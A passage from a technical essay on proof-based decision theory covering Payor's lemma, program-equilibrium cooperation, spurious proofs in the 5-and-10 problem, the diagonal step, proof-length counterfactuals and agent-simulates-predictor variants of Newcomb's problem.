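4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □x→x.
5. The system has now proved □x→x, so it can also prove □(□x→x).
6. By the assumption again, x.

To apply the lemma, let x be "both agents cooperate", and suppose that each agent cooperates if it can prove □x→x, or "if it is provable that we both cooperate, then we both do". If there is such a proof, both agents find it and cooperate. This conditional is the lemma's assumption, so the lemma implies that they do cooperate. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, an online essay, describes the idea less formally as cooperating if the other agent would cooperate in response to one's hypothetical cooperation. The essay presents this as more promising than the approach through Löb's theorem. Anything the lemma proves also follows from Löb's theorem, since step 4 is what Löb's theorem requires, but the lemma's proof is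 simpler and relies on fewer properties of □.

Payor has also sketched an agent with a limited budget, which tries longer and longer proofs up to a limit k. At each length i, it looks for a proof that if its own cooperation has a proof of at most i + C symbols, for some constant C, then its opponent cooperates. If it finds one, it cooperates. The idea is that once the agent has a proof of i symbols about its opponent, proving its own cooperation should take only slightly more than i symbols. An agent that takes longer to find a proof is therefore somewhat harder for others to reason about. Payor claims that two such agents cooperate if both limits are large enough and otherwise both defect, and that the agent can also cooperate with FairBot.

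The constant C must be chosen carefully, because in Critch's theorem checking a proof of i symbols takes up to e(i) symbols, which may be several times i. If C is too small, there may be no proof of the stated length that the agent cooperates. The conditional would then be true only because its premise was false, and would imply nothing about what the opponent does. Payor presented the design as a first attempt, without exact calculations, and thought that a weaker assumption might allow more cooperation.

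Simulation requires no proofs. Oesterheld's program, described earlier, cooperates at once with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If ε is 1%, a program that always defects gets 1.02 against it on average, because 1% of the time it cooperates unconditionally. The same defector would get 1 against DUPOC, so Oesterheld's program is slightly exploitable. With these payoffs, an opponent does best by always cooperating as long as ε is below one half.

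Here, the action the program takes when it stops early decides the outcome. If it defected at that point instead of cooperating, two copies would both defect. In a proof search the opposite happens, and two copies with large budgets both take the action that is not their default.

Oesterheld has argued that simulation also needs less computation than searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues reply that this depends on the search, because a program that tries the right proof first can finish at once, while a simulator still has to work through its nested levels. But simulation doesn't require knowing in advance which proof to try.

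Designers who don't coordinate might choose different methods, so it matters whether the methods work together. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld found that they do. For DUPOC and the simulator, the bounded Löb theorem shows why. Let p[k] be "the simulator is certain to cooperate with DUPOC(k)". If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, DUPOC finds it and cooperates. The simulator then cooperates whether it stops at once or copies DUPOC, so p[k] is true. The theorem then implies that p[k] has such a proof for large k, so both programs cooperate.

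CUPOD also cooperates with the simulator, provided that it defects only on proof that its opponent is certain to defect. The simulator cooperates unconditionally with probability ε, so no such proof exists, even if ε is only 1%. CUPOD therefore cooperates by default at every budget, and the simulator copies it. The same CUPOD would defect against its own copy if k were large.

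## Choosing which proof to act on

DIMCID defects against CooperateBot on the strength of a proof that is valid only because DIMCID defects. An agent that compares the payoffs of its actions can go wrong in the same way. The standard example is the 5-and-10 problem:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

The agent should take action 2 and get 10. Suppose that it looks for proofs about both actions, stops as soon as it has one for each, and takes the action with the higher proved payoff. It might find proofs of these two statements:

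- if A()=1 then U()=5
- if A()=2 then U()=0

It then takes action 1 and gets 5. Because the agent does not take action 2, the statement about action 2 has a false premise and is true, even though it looks false given that U pays 10 for action 2. The proof system also proves "if A()=2 then U()=10". Together the two statements about action 2 imply only that A()≠2, which is correct, so there is no contradiction.

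Some spurious proofs always exist. A stops after a finite number of steps, so writing out its whole run gives a proof that A()=1, from which "if A()=2 then U()=u" follows for every u. A can't find that proof, because the proof contains a record of A's entire search. The danger is that A could find a much shorter spurious proof.

Löb's theorem can supply them. *A Possible Resolution to Spurious Counterfactuals*, an online essay, discusses an agent whose default is action 2, the right one. The agent looks for a proof of "if A()=1 then U()=x, and if A()=2 then U()=y", and switches to action 1 if it finds one in which x is greater than y. Suppose the agent has a proof budget k, and let p be the statement with x = 5 and y = 0. If p has a proof of at most k symbols, the agent finds that proof or another one that favours action 1, and takes action 1. U then returns 5, so the first half of p is true,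 and the second half is true because its premise is false. A proof of p within the budget would therefore make p true, and by the bounded Löb theorem such a proof exists for large k. The agent gets 10 with a small budget, because it finds no proof that favours action 1, but only 5 with a large one.

### A searcher that returns only valid proofs

Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger, and gives a concrete case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). UDT is updateless decision theory, which Slepnev's agents are meant to make precise. In this case, the agent A gets a proof from another program, Q, instead of searching for one itself. A checks whether the proof is valid and shows that some action a is the best available, meaning that taking a yields a payoff u and not taking a yields at most u. If the proof passes, A takes a. Otherwise,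 A works on the problem by its own methods.

Let X be the statement "if A takes action 1 then U()=5, and if A does not take action 1 then U() is at most 5". Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, and returns it.

1. Suppose that X has a proof. Then Q finds one and passes it to A.
2. The proof passes A's check, so A takes action 1 and U returns 5.
3. The first half of X is therefore true, and the second half is true because its premise is false.
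4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the code of U, A and Q, so the proof system can carry them out too. It proves □X→X.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves X.
6. So Q does find a proof, and A takes action 1.

X refers to the output of Q because a proof cannot contain a full copy of itself. Putting a different action and its true payoff into X would make A take that action instead. Whoever writes Q can therefore choose what A does, even though Q returns only valid proofs and A checks every one. If the other branch of U returned 0 instead of 10, the same Q would lead A to the right action, but A's reason for taking it would be just as bad.

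Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* imagines an agent that relies on a module to estimate how likely logical statements are. Action 1 yields a utility of 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. The module assigns 99% probability to both "if A()=1 then U()=1" and "if A()=2 then U()=5". The agent takes action 2, and both statements are true. A designer who rated such modules by how much probability they assigned to false statements would find no fault with this one.

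### Order, length and fixed limits

Slepnev designed Q to mislead the agent, but an ordinary search can do the same by accident. If the agent acts on the first proof it finds for each action, the result depends on the order of the search. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) gives the example of a contrived proof system that lists its theorems in an unlucky order. In Newcomb's problem, an agent might first find proofs of "if I take only the closed box, I get $0" and "if I take both, I get $1,000". It would then take both boxes, which makes the first statement true.

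*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly how the search order matters in a simple model. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs, asks an oracle whether Peano arithmetic proves that the action leads to that payoff, and keeps the first payoff for which the answer is yes. The agent knows the order of its own lists. Benson-Tilsen proves that its choice depends only on the true payoff of each action and the payoff at the top of each list. In the 5-and-10 problem, if ties go to action 2, the agent takes action 1 exactly when the top payoff for action 2 is lower than both 5 and the top payoff for action 1.

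| Tested first for action 1 | Tested first for action 2 | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Action 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | Action 2 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | Action 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | Action 2 | 10 |

The failure in the top row comes from Löb's theorem. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes action 1, it also proves "if A()=2 then U()=0". The agent tests that statement first, compares 0 with 5, and takes action 1. A proof that the agent takes action 1 would therefore make it do so, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. For this argument to work, the proof system must be able to prove the order of the list. Otherwise it could not infer "the agent keeps this payoff" from "this statement has a proof". When both lists start with 0, the agent avoids action 1 only because the tie rule doesn't favor it.

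Preferring the shortest proof seems more principled, but the shortest proof can be spurious. Proving that action 2 pays 10 usually takes less work, because it requires reading only a few lines of U, while a spurious proof has to involve A's search, which is usually more complicated. If U performs a long calculation before it returns 10, however, the spurious proof can be shorter because it doesn't have to work through that calculation. Slepnev warns that a designer might introduce this problem through an innocent decision, such as having the search begin with the actions likely to have short proofs. Altering the proof system can also lengthen particular proofs. In a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev concludes that any guarantee based on proof length would depend on fine details of how the system lists its proofs, and that nobody knew how to reason about those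 details in general.

Slepnev's original agent avoids the trap by examining every proof up to a fixed length k before it acts. Suppose the proof system is sound and the proof that action 2 yields 10 is within the limit. The agent then acts on a statement that promises a payoff of at least 10, and it gets at least 10. A spurious proof that action 2 yields 0 does no harm, because the agent has also found a proof of a higher payoff for the same action. The agent cannot find a spurious proof that action 1 yields 1,000, because it would then take action 1 and the statement would be false.

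This is a good rule if k is large enough, but the agent can't know whether it is. If the good proof has 5,000 symbols and k is 3,000, the agent takes action 1. Slepnev later called the limit a "magic constant", because one can't derive it from U alone. Simply removing the limit doesn't help, because the agent still has to stop, and if it stops once it has a proof for each action, the order of the search matters again.

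### The diagonal step

Nesov's remedy was to make the agent do the opposite of whatever it can prove about itself. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives the version for an agent with an oracle for provability:

1. If the system proves A()≠a for some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u for which the system proves "if A()=a then U()=u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
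3. Take the action with the highest payoff from step 2.

If the agent ever acted at step 1, the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system never proves a falsehood, so it has no proof of A()≠a for any action a. This also rules out spurious proofs in the 5-and-10 problem, because a proof that action 2 yields 0, combined with the proof that it yields 10, would prove A()≠2.

Step 1 is the diagonal step, which its inventors also call "playing chicken with the universe". Benson-Tilsen's agent can get similar protection by putting the highest possible payoff at the top of every list, as in the bottom row of the table. If the system proved that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent would record the highest payoff for that action. It would then take that action or another with the same recorded payoff, and in a sound system it would get that payoff. Benson-Tilsen proves that no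 other search order guarantees that an agent of this kind takes the best action whatever the true payoffs are.

An agent without an oracle can only look for such proofs up to some length. Nesov's version assumes that the designer knows a number L such that the good proofs have at most L symbols. If there were also a spurious proof of at most L symbols, combining it with a good proof would prove A()≠a in slightly more than 2L symbols. The agent therefore first looks for proofs of A()≠a up to a limit M just above 2L. If L is 5,000 and joining two proofs takes 100 symbols, M has to be at least 10,100. Any spurious proof must then be longer than 5,000 symbols, so an agent that searches in order of length reaches the good proofs first.

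The commenter endoself objected that the limit M is part of the agent's code, so raising it produces a different agent. The good proofs about the new agent may be longer, so L may have to rise as well. Nesov agreed that this was possible. The designer needs a value of L that is still an upper bound on the length of the good proofs once M is set.

Choosing M is easy in the 5-and-10 problem, because the good proofs use only U's code and don't analyse A's. It is harder if U contains a second program that behaves like A, because a good proof then has to analyse A's code. If the proof only has to include the number M, its length grows with the logarithm of M, and the designer can find a suitable value. If instead the good proofs take 5,000 + M/4 symbols, and joining them takes 100, M must be at least 10,100 + M/2, so 20,200 is enough. But if they take 5,000 + M/2 symbols, M would have to be at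 least 10,100 + M, so no limit works.

### Letting the agent work out the limit

Later in March 2012, Slepnev published an algorithm that does not require anyone to know L in advance:

1. Search for proofs of statements of the form "if A()=a then U()=u" until there is at least one for every action a.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found in step 1. Search all proofs shorter than f(L) = 10^L for a proof of A()≠a, for any action a. If there is one, take that action.
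3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest payoff from step 1.

The agent gets 10 in the 5-and-10 problem because step 1 can't find a spurious proof if the proof system is sound. Suppose step 1 did find a spurious proof that action 2 pays 0. A proof has to state its conclusion, and this conclusion mentions U, so L is probably greater than the length of U's code. The good proof that action 2 pays 10 takes only a few steps through that code, so it is far shorter than 10^L. Joining the two gives a proof of A()≠2 that is also shorter than 10^L. Step 2 would find a proof of this kind and the agent would take action 2, so the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system can't do that, so step 1 can't find the spurious proof. The same argument excludes a wrong payoff for action 1. Step 2 therefore finds nothing, and the agent compares 5 with 10 and takes action 2.

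A reader asked why f has to grow so quickly and whether L + 1 would be enough. A limit of L + 1 would block a spurious proof that first establishes A()≠2 and then derives a payoff from it, since the first part would be shorter than the whole. But a spurious proof need not have this form. Suppose one of a different form has 2,000 symbols, the good proof has 5,000, and joining them takes another 100. The resulting proof of A()≠2 has 7,100 symbols. An agent that stopped searching at 2,001 symbols would miss it, but one that continued to 10²⁰⁰⁰ would find it.

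Slepnev thought that a limit of L + 1 would probably work in practice, and described the faster-growing 10^L as partly psychological reassurance that also made the agent's behaviour easier to prove. Nesov gave a better argument for 10^L. If the limit were L + 1, proofs of two different payoffs for the same action could differ in length by only ten symbols, and the difference would mean very little. With 10^L, any rival to the proofs from step 1 has to be enormously longer, because step 2 makes the agent take action a if it finds a short proof of A()≠a, so a sound system cannot contain such a proof.

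The argument fails if the good proof is longer than about 10^L, which makes a spurious proof exponentially shorter. Slepnev expected that someone could construct a malicious world of this kind but had not found one. Gaps of that size occur for the agent in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, described earlier. That agent has no diagonal step, so the example doesn't refute Slepnev's algorithm, but it makes the worry more concrete. A faster-growing f would handle more cases but wouldn't remove the problem.

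The guarantee also depends on how U is written. Replacing U with another program that has the same output may break the proof that the agent chooses well. Slepnev considered this acceptable, and I think the example supports him. Once the agent takes action 2, U always returns 10. The one-line program "return 10" has the same output, but the agent's choice makes no difference to it.

Slepnev's algorithm also has no timeout in step 1. If some action has no provable payoff, the agent may search forever, whereas an agent with a fixed limit would take its default action. Step 2 always ends, but no computer could carry it out. Even if L were only 100, the agent would have to consider proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

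### What the diagonal step costs

The diagonal step hides the agent's choice from other agents as well as from itself. Suppose an agent uses this step with a limit M and plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a DUPOC that has the same proof system and a budget well below M. If DUPOC could prove that the agent cooperates, a few more symbols would extend that proof to show that the agent does not defect. The agent would find the extended proof and defect. So DUPOC finds no proof of cooperation and defects.

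Nesov recognises that agents would do badly if nobody could predict anything about them, but points out that the diagonal step blocks only unconditional predictions. There must be no short proof that the agent cooperates, but there can still be a short proof that if the agent cooperates, its opponent cooperates. An agent that compares its options needs only the conditional statement.

Benson-Tilsen finds the diagonal step unappealing for other reasons. The agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and it might not keep the step if it could edit its own code. The step is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. These agents estimate an action's payoff by supposing that they take it, which has no clear meaning if they give the action probability 0. The natural counterpart of the diagonal step is to take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework this may raise the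 probability only to an infinitesimal.

Some agents don't need the step. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the trouble to comparing actions. An agent that only wants a payoff of at least 7 can take any action for which it proves "if I take this action, the payoff is at least 7". It never relies on a statement about an action it rejects. In the 5-and-10 problem it can't find such a proof for action 1, because it would then take action 1 and get only 5. The drawback is that someone has to choose the target. With a target of 4 the agent might take action 1, and with a target of 11 it would find no proof.

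Fallenstein considers a compromise that sounds more practical, in which the agent takes a default action unless it can prove, within a time limit, that another action is better. This brings the problem back, because the agent has to prove something about the default action to reject it. The agent that switched from 10 to 5 at the start of this section has this design.

*A Possible Resolution to Spurious Counterfactuals* proposes instead that the agent evaluate an action by considering a copy of itself that always takes that action in the situation at hand, and proving what U would return with the copy in the agent's place. These proofs are about a program with a fixed output, so Löb's theorem doesn't lead to spurious proofs, and the agent easily finds that action 2 gives 10. A commenter replied that this is basically causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, and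 that it may fail on the problems that led people to study proof-based agents. The essay acknowledges one such failure. Against an opponent that cooperates only if the agent's cooperation depends on the opponent's, a copy that always cooperates gets no cooperation in return, so the agent defects.

### Proof length as a guide to counterfactuals

A deterministic agent takes only one of its actions, so asking what another action would have led to means asking what follows from something logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call this counterpossible reasoning in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Proof search, one of the two attempts, needs some way to separate the implications that describe real consequences from those that are true only because their premise is false.

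Scott Garrabrant's early conjecture, mentioned in connection with logical time, was that proof length could identify legitimate consequences. If "if φ then ψ" has a much shorter proof than "if φ then not ψ", then ψ is a legitimate consequence of φ, even if φ is false. In Newcomb's problem, for example, "the closed box is empty" should be a consequence of "the agent takes both boxes", whether or not the agent takes both. The conjecture gives a sufficient condition, not a definition. Garrabrant deliberately left it informal, suggesting that "much shorter" could mean half as long for the time being. He also named no proof system, so that a critic could not exploit a statement with no proof in Peano arithmetic but a very short one from stronger axioms. People at the workshop where it arose called it the "trolljecture" because it seemed bound to be wrong, yet they kept failing to find a counterexample.

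In the counterexample described earlier, there is a short proof that action 1 yields 0, when one would expect it to yield 10. The proof-length rule is therefore certain of the wrong answer, whereas a reasoner who merely lacked information would be unsure what action 1 yields. This counts against one defense of the conjecture, which accepts the result because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so perhaps an agent that reasons in it should believe that taking action 1 would make arithmetic inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* compares the mistake with one that causal models avoid. To find the effects of an event in such a model, one first cuts the links between the event and its causes, so that supposing the event doesn't change what came before it. Nobody has a satisfactory way to make the same cut in a proof.

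*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* mentions a second counterexample, from Fallenstein, which shows that the diagonal step does not fix the problem. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it yields 0. A program that always took action 1 would get 10. But if an agent reasons in Peano arithmetic and uses the diagonal step, Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes action 1 only if A()≠1 has a proof, which is the condition that triggers the diagonal step. The agent therefore concludes that action 1 yields 0, takes action 2, and gets 5.

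The same essay tries to repair the conjecture by giving each statement a score between 0 and 1, but this repair also fails. The score of φ is the length of the shortest proof of "not φ" from a set of possibly contradictory axioms, divided by the combined length of the shortest proofs of φ and "not φ" from those axioms. If the shortest proof of φ has 1,000 symbols and the shortest proof of "not φ" has 9,000, φ scores 0.9. When the axioms lead quickly to a contradiction, every statement has a fairly short proof and no score can be close to 0 or 1. According to the essay, this makes some sense, because a mathematician can say a good deal about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a very long proof, were false, but very little about what it would be like if a simple sum came out differently. The scores were meant for judging an agent from outside, not for the agent's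 own use.

Later work kept the idea in a weaker form. *An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior* assigns probabilities by sampling sentences at random and accepting them one by one. If "if φ then ψ" has a simple proof, the process will probably accept the axioms that proof uses before it reaches ψ, so ψ should be likely given φ. The argument is informal and does not make φ likely given ψ. *Counterfactual Induction* builds a variant of logical induction around proof length, which gives definite answers about impossible worlds if the notion of probability is generalised. But a precise rule based on proof length can still give the wrong answer when the misleading proof is shorter.

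## When thinking longer makes the outcome worse

In Gary Drescher's "agent simulates predictor" problem, an agent loses almost a million dollars after correctly working out what someone else has done, whereas an agent that falls for a spurious proof misjudges an action it does not take. Drescher's problem is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The predictor can't run the agent to see what it will do, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has. The agent has enough time to run the predictor from start to finish.

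Once the agent has worked out the prediction, it treats it as settled, as in Demski's example of an agent and a predictor that are each logically later than the other. The agent now assigns probability 0 or 1 to the closed box being full, whichever action it supposes it will take, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor foresees this without doing the agent's long computation and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

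Slepnev formalized the problem in 2011. The predictor P has stronger axioms than the agent A but much less time, so it can consider only short proofs. Let A()=1 mean that the agent takes only the closed box, and A()=2 that it takes both. P looks for a proof of either statement and returns 1 if it proves the first. Otherwise it returns 2.

```
def U():
    closed_box = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:
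        return closed_box
    return closed_box + 1000
```

A has a large enough budget to write out P's whole search, so it can prove what P returns:

- If P returns 1, A proves "if A()=2 then U()=1,001,000". No other payoff is higher, so A takes both boxes.
- If P returns 2, A proves "if A()=1 then U()=0" and "if A()=2 then U()=1,000", and again takes both boxes.

P can prove A()=2 with a short proof that covers both cases. It needs its stronger axioms for the second case, where A might also have found a proof of "if A()=1 then U()=1,000,000" and acted on it. A's system would then be inconsistent, because it could also prove that A()=1 and that the box is empty. One of P's axioms is that A's system is consistent, so P can rule this out.

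Using different axioms for A and P also affects whether an agent could ever win. *A model of UDT without proof limits* presents the algorithm that searches up to 10^L symbols for proofs about its own choice. In the comments, a reader argued that no such agent can get the million, because if P had a short proof that A()=1, the agent would find it too, and its diagonal step would make it take both boxes. Slepnev replied that a statement with a short proof in P's system may have only a long one in A's. This algorithm still fails, but Slepnev left open whether an agent that looked for proofs of some other form could succeed.

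An agent that knows the prediction is in much the same position as one that plays Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. It has four possible plans:

| If the closed box is full | If the closed box is empty | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take it alone | Take it alone | $1,000,000, if the predictor foresees the plan |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000, if the predictor foresees the plan |
| Take it alone | Take both | $1,000,000 or $1,000; either prediction would be correct |
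| Take both | Take it alone | $1,001,000 or $0; either prediction would be wrong |

The last plan beats the first only if the predictor would fill the box more than 99.9% of the time for an agent that always does the opposite of what it predicts. Otherwise the first plan is at least as good as any other. A doesn't choose the first plan, because A compares actions after learning what is in the box, when taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more.

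### Trusting the predictor

The agent does not have to be the party with more computing power. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* compares two cases, and they are easiest to follow in an earlier version that limits proof length. One party reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but can use only proofs of up to N symbols. The other reasons in Peano arithmetic and can search through all its proofs. ZFC is much stronger than Peano arithmetic and proves that it is sound.

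| | Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, short proofs | Peano arithmetic, all proofs | Agent takes the closed box and gets $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | Peano arithmetic, all proofs | ZFC, short proofs | Agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 |

In both cases the agent looks for a proof that one of its actions pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and acts on the first proof it finds.

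In the first case, ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes only the closed box exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it does. If Peano arithmetic proves this, the agent does so, because Peano arithmetic is sound. Conversely, if the agent takes only the closed box, Peano arithmetic can prove it by writing out the agent's run, which is finite. The agent can therefore prove that the predictor will be right. It can't find a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, because it would then take both, the predictor would have predicted this, and the payoff would be $1,000. It next looks for a proof that some action pays $1,000,000, and finds one for taking only the closed box.

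The second case works like Slepnev's model, with ZFC supplying the short proof that the agent takes both boxes.

The predictor is right in both cases. In the first, the agent knows that the prediction will match its choice but doesn't know what the prediction is. In the second, it knows what the prediction is but can't prove that the predictor is reliable. One commenter noted that this gives the agent some excuse for taking both boxes, since it can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent's system proves "if A()=1 then U()=0" but not "if A()=1 then U()=1,000,000". If it had proved both or neither, the agent would at least have had no reason to prefer the wrong one.

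*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* removes the time limits. The ZFC reasoner gets an oracle that determines whether any given statement has a proof. The other reasoner gets a more powerful oracle and, as extra axioms, every true statement of the form "all numbers pass this test", where a computer can run the test on any particular number. The results are the same as before, so the agent can lose to a predictor with less computing power even when neither runs out of time.

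### Finding a long proof and acting on it

A reader of Slepnev's model asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof above a certain length would leave it with only $1,000. Another commenter answered that the agent could prove this but had no way to respond under its decision theory. On this view, finding a long proof does no harm unless the agent uses it, because only the agent's choice of boxes matters to the predictor. An agent whose code made it discard long proofs could find any number of them and still take only the closed box, and a predictor could establish this by reading the code.

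The first reader then suggested that a proof should be able to use its own length as a premise. The agent would ask what follows if it takes only the closed box because of a proof of at most n symbols, rather than just what follows if it takes only the closed box. It could then show that acting on a long proof yields at most $1,000 and that acting on a suitable short one yields $1,000,000, and choose the short one. The reader was unsure whether this would work. Slepnev wanted a decision theory that did such things automatically when needed, but admitted that the model's did not.

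Ignoring all long proofs would be a simpler rule, but it would make the agent do worse on other problems. In the prime-number problem, for example, the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1 if it can prove the right answer, and the proof may be long. The agent therefore has to work out whether it faces a problem where it should ignore long proofs or one where it should act on them, and that reasoning also takes time.

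### A predictor that runs out of time

Nesov suggested that the agent might use only a small part of its available time to decide, so that the predictor has a chance to work out what it will do. Slepnev did not know how to make this precise in general, but in March 2012 he published a related puzzle, the limited predictor problem. He gave much of the credit to Wei Dai. In this puzzle, the predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes that it will take both boxes if it has not finished by then.

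The agent from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* solves this easily because it leaves all the difficult work to the oracle, which answers at once. With two actions and four possible payoffs, the agent needs at most ten questions, two for the diagonal step and eight for the payoffs, so its running time is short and easy to bound. If the bound is below N, the oracle confirms that the predictor's simulation will finish and give the right answer, and the agent takes only the closed box.

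Slepnev at first hoped to write a program that would succeed without an oracle for every N above some minimum. This turned out to be impossible for an agent that searches through all proofs in order. Suppose N is algorithmically random, meaning that no description of it is much shorter than its digits.

1. The predictor's code has to contain N, so it is at least about log N bits long.
2. A proof about U has to quote U, which contains the predictor, so the proof is also longer than log N bits.
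3. There are about N strings of log N bits. An agent that tries them all therefore needs more than N steps before it reaches any proof about U.
4. The predictor stops the simulation after N steps and assumes that the agent will take both boxes.

If N has 40 binary digits, for example, it is at most about a trillion, and there are about a trillion strings of 40 bits to try. Giving the predictor more time does not help, because a larger N takes more digits to write and the search grows to match. But the argument depends on blind search. The agent can read U's source code, so a better search method could copy N from there instead of trying strings until it found the right digits.

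Slepnev's third result covers values of N that are enormous but have a short description. The agent uses a version of the algorithm with the limit f(L) = 10^L, adapted to account for its own running time. If L is the length of the proofs it needs, g(L) is an upper bound on the number of steps it takes before it acts. The agent succeeds whenever N is greater than g(L). If L is 1,000, for example, the agent must check all proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols, which takes at least 2^(10¹⁰⁰⁰) steps.

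| N | Can a short proof quote N? | Does the agent finish in N steps? |
|---|---|---|
| A random number with 1,000 digits | No | No |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | Yes | No |
| 2^(2^(2¹²)) | Yes | Yes |

The last number works because 2^(2¹²) is about 10¹²³³, so N is about 2^(10¹²³³). In general g is doubly exponential, and the predictor's code has to define N with at least three layers of exponents or a more compact notation. The predictor still has a time limit, but the limit is far longer than the time the agent uses, which is the reverse of the situation in Drescher's problem.

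The agent would most naturally prove that it gets $1,000,000 if it takes only the closed box and finishes within N steps. To drop the time condition, it would have to prove when its own search will end, which depends on what proofs it finds. A reader had asked whether the agent has to represent its running time explicitly, since any proof about its payoff would seem to include that information anyway. Slepnev at first thought the reader might be right, but the reader eventually agreed that a proof of when the search ends might not be short.

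### Running time as a choice

Slepnev points out that an agent could choose other facts about itself the same way it chooses its output. A program could work out how the payoff depends on both its output and its running time, choose the best combination, and then keep running until the chosen time is up. It could choose its memory use the same way.

To do this, the program has to calculate how long it has been running. Slepnev compares this with writing a program that prints its own source code, which is awkward but possible. Such a program could deliberately waste time, or make sure that it ran for an even number of clock cycles. If it was ready to answer after 5,001 cycles and only even numbers earned a reward, it would wait one more cycle.

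The limited predictor problem doesn't need anything so elaborate. Returning the same answer sooner never hurts, so the agent only has to avoid taking too long. Slepnev's algorithm therefore handles a class of problems in which the payoff depends on the output and the running time, and returning the same output earlier is never worse. This class includes ordinary Newcomb problems, where the running time doesn't affect the payoff.

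An agent might also learn from experience how long to think. In a later online discussion, one participant sketched a learning agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against a predictor. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's state and tries to simulate it. This works as long as the agent doesn't run any program that takes too much computation for the predictor to simulate. If the agent does, the predictor may assume that it will defect. The predictor then does whatever it expects the agent to do. Over time, the agent can learn that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor will cooperate too. If the agent can't exploit the predictor, mutual cooperation is the best result available, and the agent settles on it.

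The agent in this sketch must care enough about later rounds to use early ones to learn. Demski objected that the agent would then have no reason to take only the closed box in its last problem of this kind, even though a predictor that had learned from similar cases could foresee this and leave the box empty. The other participant questioned whether a much weaker predictor could be reliable in the first round, since the agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski replied that the agent could do this but would have no reason to.

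### Looking for the right moment to stop

Demski has argued that an agent that relies on proofs probably can't find the right time to stop thinking in Drescher's problem, even if it can choose how long to think. In this version of the problem, the predictor has time T1 to look for a proof that the agent takes only the closed box. It uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The agent uses Peano arithmetic alone and has a much longer time, T2.

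Suppose first that the agent's designer makes it stop at T0, which is much shorter than T1 but long enough to find some useful proofs. The agent can then reason that if it takes only the closed box, there is a short proof that it does so, the predictor will find that proof, and the payoff will be $1,000,000. The agent can reason this way without knowing whether the predictor's axioms are sound, because the proof exists either way. If the axioms are sound, the agent will not find a proof of a higher payoff, so it takes only the closed box.

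T0 may have to be far shorter than T1. The obvious way to prove what a program does is to describe the contents of its memory after each step. For a program that runs for a million steps, such a proof could take around a trillion symbols, and the predictor would still have to find it.

An agent that always stopped at T0 would do badly on problems that reward longer thought. Ideally, it would notice when it had reached the last good moment to stop. It would reason that if it took the closed box now, the predictor could prove this and the payoff would be $1,000,000, but that if it continued, the predictor could no longer follow it and the payoff would be $1,000 at most. To reach this conclusion, the agent must be at a stage where two things are true:

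- It is early enough that the agent can prove that the predictor would be able to prove its choice if it acted now.
- It is late enough that the agent can prove that the predictor makes no false predictions in the time it has. Otherwise, the agent can't exclude the possibility that the predictor will fill the box by mistake, in which case it could think for longer, take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

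Demski thinks the bounded Löb theorem makes it very unlikely that any proof length satisfies both conditions, but does not prove that none does. The argument that an agent stopping at T0 would succeed is fairly straightforward.

Known results about consistency proofs make the conjecture plausible, at least for agents that search blindly. To trust a predictor that uses proofs of up to n symbols, the agent has to do something close to proving that the predictor's system has no proof of a contradiction within about n symbols. By Friedman's lower bound, this would take at least n^ε symbols, for some constant ε above 0, even if the agent used the same system. The predictor's system is stronger, so if Pudlák's conjecture is right, no polynomial bound in n is enough.

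The first condition sets a much lower limit. An agent that has searched all proofs of up to m symbols has taken at least about 2^m steps. A full record of its run fits within n symbols only if m is less than log n, which for large n is far smaller than n^ε. Such an agent would become too slow for the predictor long before it had grounds to trust the predictor. This estimate is not a proof, because the predictor might have a proof of the agent's choice that is much shorter than a full record of the agent's run, and a weaker guarantee than consistency might be enough for the agent.

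Demski thinks a suitable window quite likely exists for logical inductors, since they can learn to trust a stronger system's predictions without proving that system consistent. This is also a conjecture, but it is the main reason for using an inductor's early beliefs to choose a policy.

### Whether the problem is a fair test

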